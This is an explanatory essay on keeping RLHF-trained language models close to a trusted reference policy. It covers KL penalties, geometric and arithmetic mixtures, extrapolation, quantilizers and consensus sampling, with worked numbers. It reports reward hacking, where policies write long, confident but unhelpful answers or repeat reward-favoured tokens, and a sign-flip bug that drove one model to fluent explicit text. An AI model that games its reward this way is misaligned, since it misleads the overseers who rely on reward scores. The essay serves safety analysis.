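# Geometric mixtures with a reference policy: keeping a model's training data close to trusted behaviour

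## Why models are trained to stay close to a reference policy

A reference policy is a language model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, that developers compare another model against as they train it. They want this comparison because they often train models on text the models wrote themselves, which can move a model far from behaviour they had reason to trust. The most common way to keep a model close to its reference is to add a penalty to the training objective. Another is to draw text from a geometric mixture of the two, which multiplies a power of one model's probabilities by a power of the other's. Both methods act on the models' probabilities.

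### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

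The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this factorisation as the basis of nearly all current models. The product shrinks fast. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is why practitioners add up logarithms instead. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that softmax gives every token some probability, so every possible response has some too, even one that people would say the model would never write.

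In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns probabilities to complete responses, which are the actions, given a prompt, which is the situation. The current policy, π, is the model at a given step of training, and μ is the reference policy. We write π(y) for the probability that π gives to response y, omitting the prompt.

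### Learning from examples and from judgements

After initial training on huge amounts of text, a model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable, token by token. The resulting model often becomes the reference policy μ.

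Imitation gives the model no information about which of two decent answers is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave an early and clear version of the remedy, using summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled summaries and asked people which of two was better. They fitted a reward model, a network that gives each summary a single score r, to those choices. Then they trained the policy by reinforcement learning to raise its score, after which one can collect fresh samples and go round again. The link between scores and choices was the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

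1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points 88%.

Giving each response a single score forces preferences to be transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) lists this restriction among the main weaknesses of reward models. A preference model avoids it by taking two responses at once and estimating the probability that a person prefers the first. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a reward model also depends on which policy wrote the responses people compared, even with unlimited data, whereas an ideal preference model would not. With finite data, a preference model may depend on that policy too, because its accuracy on a given kind of response depends on how many comparisons included responses of that kind. Using a preference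 model therefore reduces the difficulty described next but doesn't remove it.

### A model that writes its own training data

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes offline training data, which typically come from a fixed policy, from online data, which can come from the current policy. A fixed dataset is cheap and convenient, but it limits what developers can check, because training may settle on a policy that fits the dataset well yet favours responses outside it. Online data keep the training examples close to what the model now writes.

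Responses and human labels can each be collected online or offline, independently of each other, and the choice can matter a lot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared a reward model retrained on new human labels throughout training with one fitted only to samples from the original model. On Reddit summaries, people preferred the policy trained with continuing labels 71% of the time. On simpler tasks of writing in a given style, the two policies did about equally well. These results are old and come from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, but policies are still trained on far more episodes than there are human labels. In this study, the reward model had at most 60,000 labels and the policy trained for two million episodes, so nearly every score the policy received was an extrapolation.

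Training against a reward model creates a feedback loop. The current policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable in the next batch. After enough rounds, the policy produces responses unlike any that people compared, but the reward model still scores them. Ackermann and colleagues showed that collecting more labels on the starting model's responses may not help. If the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, its best fit to those responses is generally not its best fit to the responses the policy writes now, so training can miss the best policy even with unlimited data. When they reweighted the existing labels toward the kind of response the current policy favoured, the share of a small model's summaries that beat the human-written ones rose from 63% to 74%, as judged by a larger reward model instead of people.

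Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores highly on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert gives the examples of long, confident answers that help nobody, and of rare tokens that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model favours them. Reward hacking differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A reward-hacking policy may also get high scores from the reward model on new prompts, but those scores don't reflect what the reward was meant to measure.

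The loop also runs through supervised fine-tuning, as a harmless case shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic through several generations of production models. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and the reward meant to encourage that personality favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. Yet the tic also grew, by nearly the same proportion, in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes this partly to model-written responses going back into the fine-tuning data, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The company removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but a less funny or less visible tic could have gone unnoticed for longer.

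Developers need not avoid training a model on its own samples. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which models that learned a new task from their own samples forgot less of their earlier abilities than models fine-tuned on outside examples. The trained model's distance from the initial model predicted how much it forgot (R² = 0.96), so this distance is worth measuring whatever the source of the data.

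### Measuring the distance

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / μ(y)),

with the sum running over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so in practice one samples responses from π, computes log π(y) − log μ(y) for each, and averages.

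The order of the two policies matters. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, one acceptable and one bad:

| Chance of the bad answer under μ | Chance under π | KL(π‖μ) | KL(μ‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In the first row, KL(π‖μ) is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01), or 1.61 nats. In the second row, the bad answer is ten thousand times rarer under the reference, and KL(π‖μ) nearly quadruples. It averages over π's outputs, so it grows when π often does something μ almost never does. KL(μ‖π) hardly changes, because it averages over μ's outputs, which almost never include the bad answer. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls KL(π‖μ) a robust, "safety-conscious" way to enforce closeness, and notes that other common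 measures of distance can stay small in the same situation.

In the third row, the policy makes the bad answer ten thousand times more likely than the reference did, but the divergence is only 0.08 nats because the bad answer is still just one response in a hundred and contributes little to the average. A small divergence therefore limits how often the policy can do what μ almost never does, but it still allows some rare responses to become much more likely.

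The names for the two directions of KL divergence are inconsistent. Lambert calls KL(π‖μ) the reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the same expression, taken over next tokens, the forward KL. Writing out the arguments is safer than relying on either name.

### The KL-penalised objective

Developers put the divergence to work by subtracting it from the reward. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

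E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π‖μ),

where E[r(y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from π, and τ, a positive number, sets the strength of the penalty. Equivalently, each response earns r(y) − τ · log(π(y)/μ(y)). Ackermann and colleagues used τ = 0.05 as their default. At that setting, a response to which π gives a hundred times the probability that μ does loses about 0.23 points of reward, and the policy will keep favouring it only if the reward model's score makes up the difference. In common implementations, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the score arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty falls token by token.

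Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same τ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference policy, so in some experiments they adjusted τ during training to reach a target divergence. Even so, Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use a penalty of this form in 2026.

Researchers have given several reasons for penalising a policy's distance from the reference policy μ. The most relevant to reward hacking is that μ, or a model much like it, wrote the responses people compared, so a policy near μ produces the kind of responses on which the reward model has been tested. Stiennon and colleagues also wanted the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it for part of the task itself. Their labellers judged only the style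 of a continuation, and closeness to μ was supposed to keep it coherent and on topic.

### What it means to trust a reference

None of those reasons requires μ to be safe. A policy kept close to a reference too unsafe to release can still write good English and stay where the reward model is accurate. People often call the reference the trusted model, but "trusted" needs a narrow meaning here. For Cohen and colleagues, a trusted policy only has to be trusted to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. A model might deserve trust not to help with a cyberattack, for example, even if it deserves no trust on medical dosages.

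The reference policy μ can play two roles, and the literature shifts between them. In the first, μ is a safe model that training should stay close to. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) treats it this way, as a strong baseline that encodes "prior knowledge and safe behavior". In the second, μ is only a starting point, fluent and capable but not yet aligned. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) begins by observing that pretrained models tend to produce offensive, biased, harmful or dishonest text, and the purpose of training is to move away from such behaviour. Many references used in practice fall between the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) credits the usual fine-tuned reference with fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses, while Calandriello and colleagues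 say only that it typically behaves acceptably in some respects, though not all.

Staying close to a reference policy can keep a model's text fluent without keeping it safe, as an accident in 2019 showed. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training favoured low-rated text while still pulling the model toward natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, fluently and whatever the prompt.

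Even when the signs in the objective are correct, the KL penalty preserves some of the faults of an imperfect reference. If μ gives bad outputs some probability, so does the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes that, near this optimum, any further reduction in bad outputs must lower the objective.

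The KL penalty adjusts a response's reward after the current policy has written it. Developers can also intervene earlier, by drawing training responses from a mixture of the current policy π and the reference policy μ. Calandriello and colleagues call this regularised sampling, and they use a geometric mixture. Whether this is useful for safety depends on what blending with the reference preserves and when it fails.

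## The geometric mixture and its link to the KL penalty

A geometric mixture of the current policy π and the reference policy μ gives each response y the probability

m(y) = π(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β / Z,

where the normaliser Z is the sum of π(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β over all responses. The mixing weight β is the exponent on the reference, so m equals π at β = 0 and μ at β = 1. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

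The more familiar blend is the arithmetic mixture, (1−β)π(y) + βμ(y). Sampling from it is easy: pick the reference with probability β and the current policy otherwise, then use that model for the whole response. With three possible responses and β = 0.5, the two blends differ:

| Response | π | μ | Geometric mixture | Arithmetic mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
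| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

In the geometric case, A and C each get √(0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.265, and B gets √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2. These add up to Z ≈ 0.729, and dividing by Z gives the probabilities in the table. B ends up with more than the 0.2 that each model gives it because A and C each have a low probability under one of the models, and a low number lowers a product more than it lowers a sum.

A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers with the same weights. Each term of Z is therefore at most (1−β)π(y) + βμ(y). These bounds sum to 1 over all responses, so Z is at most 1. For β strictly between 0 and 1, Z equals 1 only when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it falls towards zero as they favour increasingly different responses.

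Taking logarithms turns the definition into an average:

log m(y) = (1−β) log π(y) + β log μ(y) − log Z.

Comparing two responses takes little compute, because the last term is the same for every response and cancels. The odds of A against B are 3.5 under π, 0.5 under μ and √(3.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.32 under the mixture. Drawing a new response from the mixture is much harder, and in practice developers approximate it one token at a time.

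Statisticians also use both mixtures to combine forecasts. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) gives linear pooling as the usual name for the arithmetic mixture, and logarithmic pooling or a product of experts for the geometric one. The geometric mixture is attractive for training language models because of how it fits with KL divergence.

### The distribution closest to both models

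Let p be any distribution over responses. KL(p‖m) is the average, over responses drawn from p, of log p(y) − log m(y). Substitute the formula for log m(y), and split log p(y) into (1−β) log p(y) + β log p(y). The terms then regroup into two divergences and a constant:

KL(p‖m) = (1−β) · KL(p‖π) + β · KL(p‖μ) + log Z.

Moving log Z to the other side gives

(1−β) · KL(p‖π) + β · KL(p‖μ) = KL(p‖m) − log Z.

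The left side is a weighted sum of p's divergences from the two models. On the right, Z does not depend on p, and KL(p‖m) is zero when p = m and positive otherwise. The geometric mixture m is therefore the only distribution that minimizes the weighted sum, and the minimum is −log Z, which is 0.316 nats in the three-response example.

*Annealed Importance Sampling with q-Paths* (Brekelmans, Masrani and colleagues, 2020) credits this view of the mixture to Grosse, Maddison and Salakhutdinov (2013). *Grounded Decoding* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for next-token distributions. It weights the first divergence by 1 and the second by ρ, which corresponds to β = ρ/(1+ρ), so equal weights mean β = 0.5.

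The result depends on the order of the arguments. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that with the divergences reversed, as KL(π‖p) and KL(μ‖p), the closest distribution is the arithmetic mixture. The three-response example shows both results:

| Blend | Average divergence of the blend from the two models | Average divergence of the two models from the blend |
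|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.316 | 0.268 |
| Arithmetic | 0.331 | 0.253 |

KL(p‖μ) averages over p's outputs, so minimising it favours a blend that avoids outputs that are very unlikely under either model. KL(μ‖p) becomes large when p gives very little probability to outputs that are common under μ, so minimising it favours a blend that keeps the common outputs of both models.

The identity also simplifies training with two penalties. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model in rounds, aiming to keep each new policy close to both the previous round's policy and the base model. They showed that a weighted sum of the two KL penalties equals, up to a constant, a single penalty for diverging from the geometric mixture of those two models. Their loss function compares two responses to the same prompt, so Z cancels.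 For sampling, their main experiments used arithmetic mixtures of earlier policies, and they concluded that their method for training a geometric sampler needed more work.

### Mixing as a stronger penalty

The KL-penalised objective, E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π‖μ), has an exact solution. Written out, the objective is the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(y) + τ log μ(y) − τ log π(y).

Define a new policy π*(y) = μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / C, where C is the sum of μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) over all responses. Taking logarithms shows that r(y) + τ log μ(y) equals τ log π*(y) + τ log C. Substituting this turns the objective into

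τ log C − τ · KL(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and the objective is largest when that term is zero, at π = π*. To get the best policy, we multiply each of the reference's probabilities by exp(r/τ) and rescale them to sum to 1. At τ = 0.05, if one response scores 0.1 points more than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the solution in this form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting derivatives to zero.

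Now mix this optimum with the reference. Leaving out the constants,

π*(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β ∝ μ(y)^(1−β) · exp((1−β)r(y)/τ) · μ(y)^β = μ(y) · exp((1−β)r(y)/τ).

The two powers of μ combine into μ, and the reward is multiplied by 1−β. The mixture is therefore the optimal policy for the same reward under the stronger KL penalty τ/(1−β).

We can check this with the three-response example. If τ = 1 and the rewards for A, B and C are 1.95, 0 and −1.95, then exp(r/τ) is about 7, 1 and 1/7. Multiplying μ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) by these factors gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which is the example's π. Doubling the penalty to τ = 2 changes the factors to about 2.65, 1 and 0.38, and the products to 0.265, 0.2 and 0.265. These are the same three numbers that mixing at β = 0.5 gave before rescaling.

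Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) derived this relation in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. The optimal policy for any penalty strength is a geometric mixture of the reference and the optimal policy for any other strength. They concluded that a developer who has trained a model at one strength can approximate the models for other strengths by mixing it with the reference, without training again.

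*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and the penalty strength τ by the same number leaves the optimum unchanged. Mixing at β = 0.25 is therefore also equivalent to keeping τ fixed and cutting every reward by a quarter.

| Mixing weight β | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.14 τ |
| 0.25 | 1.33 τ |
| 0.375 | 1.60 τ |
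| 0.5 | 2 τ |
| 0.75 | 4 τ |

Low weights have worked best in training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* tested weights from 0.125 to 0.75 on summarisation and got its best results between 0.125 and 0.375. Calandriello and colleagues tried only 0.125 and 0.25. These differences in weight make only small changes to the penalty strength. Calandriello and colleagues also tried τ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, where each step changed the penalty by a factor of two or five.

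Both experiments used a preference model, in which a response's score depends on the policy that wrote the competing response. Calandriello and colleagues proved that the factor 1/(1−β) still applies in this setting once training has converged. It strengthens the penalty only for the mixture, so a developer who trains with the mixture but deploys π alone gets a policy subject only to the penalty τ.

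### What the equivalence requires

The derivation assumes that π is the exact optimum among all possible distributions. Real training adjusts a network's parameters for a limited time, so it only approximates this optimum. Liu and colleagues therefore expected a mixture to perform much like a model retrained with the stronger penalty, but not identically.

Any policy π that gives every response some probability, even a partly trained one, is the exact optimum for some reward under the penalty τ. That reward is τ · log(π(y)/μ(y)), called the policy's implicit reward. Mixing π with μ gives the optimum for the same implicit reward under the penalty τ/(1−β). If training was imperfect, the implicit reward differs from the one the developers specified. For example, if a policy has picked up a verbal tic that the specified reward does not favour, mixing weakens the tic along with everything else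 the policy has learned, whereas the optimum for the specified reward under a stronger penalty would show the tic no more often than the reference does.

The reference in the mixture must be the same as the one in the penalty. If training penalised divergence from an older model μ₀ and the developer then mixes in a different model μ, the result is proportional to μ₀(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β · exp((1−β)r(y)/τ). This mixture both strengthens the penalty and changes the reference.

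Finally, the probabilities must be those of whole responses. Mixing and rescaling at each token generally gives a different distribution.

### Extrapolating away from the reference

The formula also allows β to be below 0 or above 1. A negative β moves the blend away from the reference, beyond the current policy. At β = −1 the blend is proportional to π(y)²/μ(y), and in the three-response example the probabilities become 0.958, 0.039 and 0.003. The equivalent penalty is τ/2, so the reward counts for twice as much. The KL identity still holds, and this blend minimises 2 · KL(p‖π) − KL(p‖μ), which is lower when p is closer to π and farther from μ. A β above 1 moves the blend past the reference, and at β = 2 the blend is the optimum for the reward with its sign reversed.

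Extrapolation is riskier than interpolation. When β is between 0 and 1, π(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β lies between π(y) and μ(y). When β is outside that range, the product can exceed both by any amount. At β = −1, for example, it equals π(y)²/μ(y), which is enormous if μ(y) is small enough, so a slight error in a tiny probability can produce a large error in the blend. Brekelmans and colleagues note that log Z, the log of the normaliser, is a convex function of β. Since log Z is zero at β = 0 and β = 1, Z is at least 1 outside that interval. In the example, Z is about 5.1 at β = −1.

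Liu and colleagues illustrated this with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and a token-by-token approximation of the mixture. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the reference model gave instructions and the aligned model refused. At β = −9, the mixture still refused, but its words ran together and the text began to lose coherence. Moving away from the reference made sense up to a point here, because the reference was the less safe model. When the reference is the trusted model, a negative β moves the mixture away from the behaviour it is meant to stay close to.

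Researchers have since used extrapolation in distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) multiplies the reward implied by the teacher and a reference model by a scaling factor. The reference is the student's starting policy by default. A factor above 1 moves the student's target past the teacher, away from the reference. An earlier method, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024), extrapolated models' weights rather than their probabilities.

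The choice of reference affects how far such a target moves. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on flow-matching generative models, considers a reference that already reflects a fraction ρ of the teacher's reward. In the notation used here, the blend's effective reward weight is then 1 − β(1−ρ). At β = −1, the weight is 2 if the reference reflects none of the reward and 1.5 if it reflects half. The formula also holds for β between 0 and 1, where mixing in the reference weakens the reward's effect less if the reference already reflects part of the reward.

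A fixed β can also move the target by very different amounts within a single response. *D²-OPD* (2026) explains that the size of the log-ratio between teacher and reference varies from token to token, so the same coefficient may barely change the target at one token and move it far from the teacher at another. The method therefore limits the target's KL divergence from the teacher at each token and adjusts the coefficient to stay within that limit. This keeps the target near a teacher whose behaviour developers can observe and test.

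### Several references

The same algebra works for any number of models. With references μ₁ to μ_K and weights β₁ to β_K that add up to one, the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of divergences is proportional to μ₁(y)^β₁ · … · μ_K(y)^β_K. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses this to solve the penalised objective exactly for several references. The best policy is their geometric mixture multiplied by exp(r/τ) and rescaled. An earlier method by Le and colleagues (2024) maximised a lower bound on the objective, which led to a weighted harmonic mean of the references instead.

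When the references differ, every policy incurs a penalty. If every reward is zero, the highest possible value of the objective is τ log Z, which is negative unless the references are identical. With π and μ from the three-response example as two equally weighted references, the smallest possible penalty is 0.316τ.

If the reward and the penalty strength are the same for each reference, optimising a policy against each reference separately and then mixing the results gives the same policy as mixing the references first and optimising once. The exponents in the mixture add up to one, so the factor exp(r/τ) is the same either way. *Information from coincidences* (2026) describes the equivalent property in statistics, where combining several forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same answer as updating each forecast first. It notes that logarithmic pooling is the only way of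 combining forecasts that has this property.

A developer might want several references because each is trustworthy on a different matter. The geometric mixture gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under even one reference, whereas the arithmetic mixture allows every response that at least one reference allows. But language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice each reference's influence depends on its weight. If one reference makes a response a million times less likely than the others do, the product of powers falls by a factor of 1,000 when that reference has a weight of 0.5, but only about 32 when its weight is 0.25.

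## Which behaviours of the reference the mixture keeps

A geometric mixture is much better at avoiding responses that the reference μ makes very unlikely than at reproducing what μ usually does, including good behaviours that developers want to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests. Its treatment of very unlikely responses matters because language models almost never give a response zero probability.

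### A bound on bad events

Let B be a set of responses to avoid, such as every response containing working malware, and let π(B) and μ(B) be the total probabilities that the two models give to this set. By Hölder's inequality, any two lists of non-negative numbers a and b satisfy

Σ a^(1−β) · b^β ≤ (Σ a)^(1−β) · (Σ b)^β.

Let a and b be the probabilities that π and μ give to each response in B. The left side is then the mixture's total for B before rescaling, and dividing by Z gives

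m(B) ≤ π(B)^(1−β) · μ(B)^β / Z.

The two sides are equal if B contains a single response. To use the bound, a developer needs values for π(B), μ(B) and Z. The normaliser Z is the average of (μ(y)/π(y))^β over responses drawn from π, so samples from the current policy are enough to estimate it. Z is at least exp(−β · KL(π‖μ)), so a developer who already tracks the KL divergence can get a looser bound without estimating Z.

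Measuring μ(B) is harder. A developer who checks three million responses from the reference and finds no bad ones can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that μ(B) is below one in a million.

### Two possible responses

The calculation is simplest when a prompt has only two possible responses. As before, the mixture's odds are the weighted geometric mean of the two models' odds. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* shows that, in this two-response case, the mixture's probability for each response always lies between the two models' probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the same rule as averaging log-odds.

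Suppose the current policy π gives a bad answer half the time and the reference μ gives it one time in a million. The odds of the bad answer are then 1 under π and about 10⁻⁶ under μ. At β = 0.25 the mixture's odds are 1^0.75 × (10⁻⁶)^0.25 ≈ 0.032, or a probability of 3.1%. An arithmetic mixture with the same weights gives the bad answer 37.5% of the time. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5, weighted equally, also combine to about 0.03. The reference has half as much weight at β = 0.25, so it has to give the bad answer one time in a million, rather than one in a thousand, to have the same effect.

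| Mixing weight β | Bad answer, geometric mixture | Bad answer, arithmetic mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 15% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 3.1% | 37.5% |
| 0.375 | 0.56% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 0.667 | 0.01% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 0.003% | 12.5% |

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* got its best results with weights of 0.125 to 0.375. In this example, those weights leave the bad answer thousands of times more common than it is under the reference. Keeping its probability to one in ten thousand requires a β of about two thirds, which is equivalent to tripling the KL penalty.

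Suppose the reference refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, but training has cut the current policy's refusals to one in a million. The odds of a refusal are 99 under μ and 10⁻⁶ under π. At β = 0.25, the geometric mixture's odds are (10⁻⁶)^0.75 × 99^0.25 ≈ 0.0001, so it refuses about 0.01% of the time. The arithmetic mixture refuses about 25% of the time because a quarter of its responses are sampled from the reference. The geometric mixture would need a β of about 0.75 to refuse half the time.

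If either model makes a response very unlikely, the other has trouble restoring it in the mixture. Suppose the reference refuses 99% of the time and the policy refuses one time in a million. The log-odds of refusal are 4.6 for the reference and −13.8 for the policy, so the reference's preference for refusing is only a third as strong as the policy's preference against it. A 99% refusal rate still leaves 1% compliance, so the reference avoids complying much less strongly than the policy avoids refusing. But even if the reference complied with only one request in a billion, the mixture would refuse just 0.6% of the time.

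The same formula covers other cases, here again at β = 0.25:

| Behaviour | Under μ | Under π | Geometric mixture | Arithmetic mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer that the reference never gives | 0 | 50% | 0 | 37.5% |
| Bad habit that training has firmly established | 0.0001% | 99% | 50% | 74% |
| Useful warning that training has made less common | 90% | 30% | 48% | 45% |
| Fault that both models share | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

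Mixing suppresses a bad habit more effectively before the policy has fully learned it. When the policy gives the bad answer half the time, mixing reduces that to 3.1%, but when the policy gives it 99% of the time, mixing reduces it only to 50%. The choice of mixture hardly matters for the warning, which is neither very rare nor nearly certain under either model.

### When each outcome covers many responses

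Refusing and complying are categories, and each covers countless wordings. Write G for all the responses outside B. Within B, each model has its own distribution over wordings, and mixing those two distributions gives a normaliser Z_B. Define Z_G in the same way for G. Then

m(B)/m(G) = [π(B)/π(G)]^(1−β) · [μ(B)/μ(G)]^β · Z_B/Z_G.

If there is only one bad response and one good one, Z_B and Z_G are both 1 and the last factor disappears. If the models word bad answers alike but good answers very differently, with Z_B = 1 and Z_G = 0.1, the odds of a bad answer are ten times higher, and the 3.1% above becomes 24%. This factor may sometimes help, since refusals are often short and formulaic while helpful answers vary a lot. But making the odds of a refusal ten times higher would raise its probability only from 0.01% to 0.1%.

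A geometric mixture can also make a bad answer more likely than either model does. Suppose π and μ each give the bad answer 1% of the time. π gives one good answer 98% of the time and another 1% of the time, and μ does the reverse. At β = 0.5, each good answer gets about 0.099 before rescaling and the bad answer gets 0.01. After rescaling, the bad answer has a probability of 4.8%.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* gives a more extreme example. Each of several models puts nearly all its probability on a different response, and their equal-weight mixture gives every response the same probability. With three models, a response with a one-in-a-million probability under two of them has a probability of one third in the mixture. Two models suppress each response by the same amount, so the suppression cancels out when the mixture is rescaled.

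None of this can happen with an arithmetic mixture. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) credits McConway and Wagner with proving that arithmetic pooling is the only method that agrees with the members whenever they all agree completely and makes the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities the members give to that event. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that, in practice, one can add up the probabilities of several outcomes before or after arithmetic pooling and get the same answer, but with geometric pooling the order matters. It also reports that no formula can combine this property with geometric pooling's consistency when forecasts are updated on new evidence.

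A developer who has measured π(B) and μ(B) can therefore calculate exactly how often an arithmetic mixture will produce a bad response. For a geometric mixture, the developer also has to measure how much the two models' wordings overlap, or sample from the mixture and count the bad responses.

### Limits on each response

The mixture multiplies the reference's probability for a response y by (π(y)/μ(y))^(1−β)/Z. This factor has no fixed upper limit, unlike the corresponding factor in other ways of combining models.

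Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. They split the data so that each work appeared in only one half, trained a model on each half and combined the two models. One version was a geometric mixture with β = 0.5. The other took the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each response and rescaled the results to add up to one. In their example, each model has memorised one text, which it recites half the time, and never produces the other model's text. Under both versions, the probability of either text is zero, whereas an arithmetic mixture would recite one of them half the time.

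The two versions behave differently when each model gives the other's memorised text a small probability instead of zero. If that probability is one in a billion, the geometric mixture produces the text about 45 times in a million. The version based on minimums produces it about twice in a billion, because rescaling only doubles the smaller probability.

Rescaling forces a mixture to answer even when the models hardly overlap. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, let the system abstain instead. Their algorithm takes k models, of which at least s are presumed safe, though nobody needs to know which ones. It works in rounds:

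1. Pick a model at random and draw a response from it.
2. Average the s smallest probabilities that the models give to this response, and divide by the average of all k.
3. Accept the response with that probability, or start another round.
4. Abstain if R rounds pass without an acceptance.

The chance of a bad response is at most R times the average for the s safest models. With π and μ as the two models, s = 1 and R = 10, the algorithm gives the bad answer about twice in a million attempts, compared with half the time for π and once in a million for μ. It abstains about once in a thousand attempts. For the dangerous request that μ usually refuses, it abstains 90% of the time, which has much the same effect as refusing. On harmless prompts, however, abstaining is a real drawback, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even benign language models may overlap very little. The drawback is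 smaller when producing training data, since a developer can drop a prompt, provided that the dropped prompts aren't the ones the model most needs to learn from.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which needs only the reference and a reward. It sorts actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). With q = 0.1, it samples from the best tenth of what the reference would do. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. A set of actions B that has probability μ(B) under the reference therefore has probability at most μ(B)/q under the quantilizer. At q = 0.1, a one-in-a-million event under the reference has at most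 a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance, however much the reward favours it.

The geometric mixture has a comparable limit only if the reward has a limited range. When π is the optimum for a KL penalty of τ = 0.05 and rewards vary by at most one point, mixing at β = 0.25 can make a response up to e¹⁵ (more than three million) times as likely as it is under the reference. A limit that high gives no real protection against an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference.

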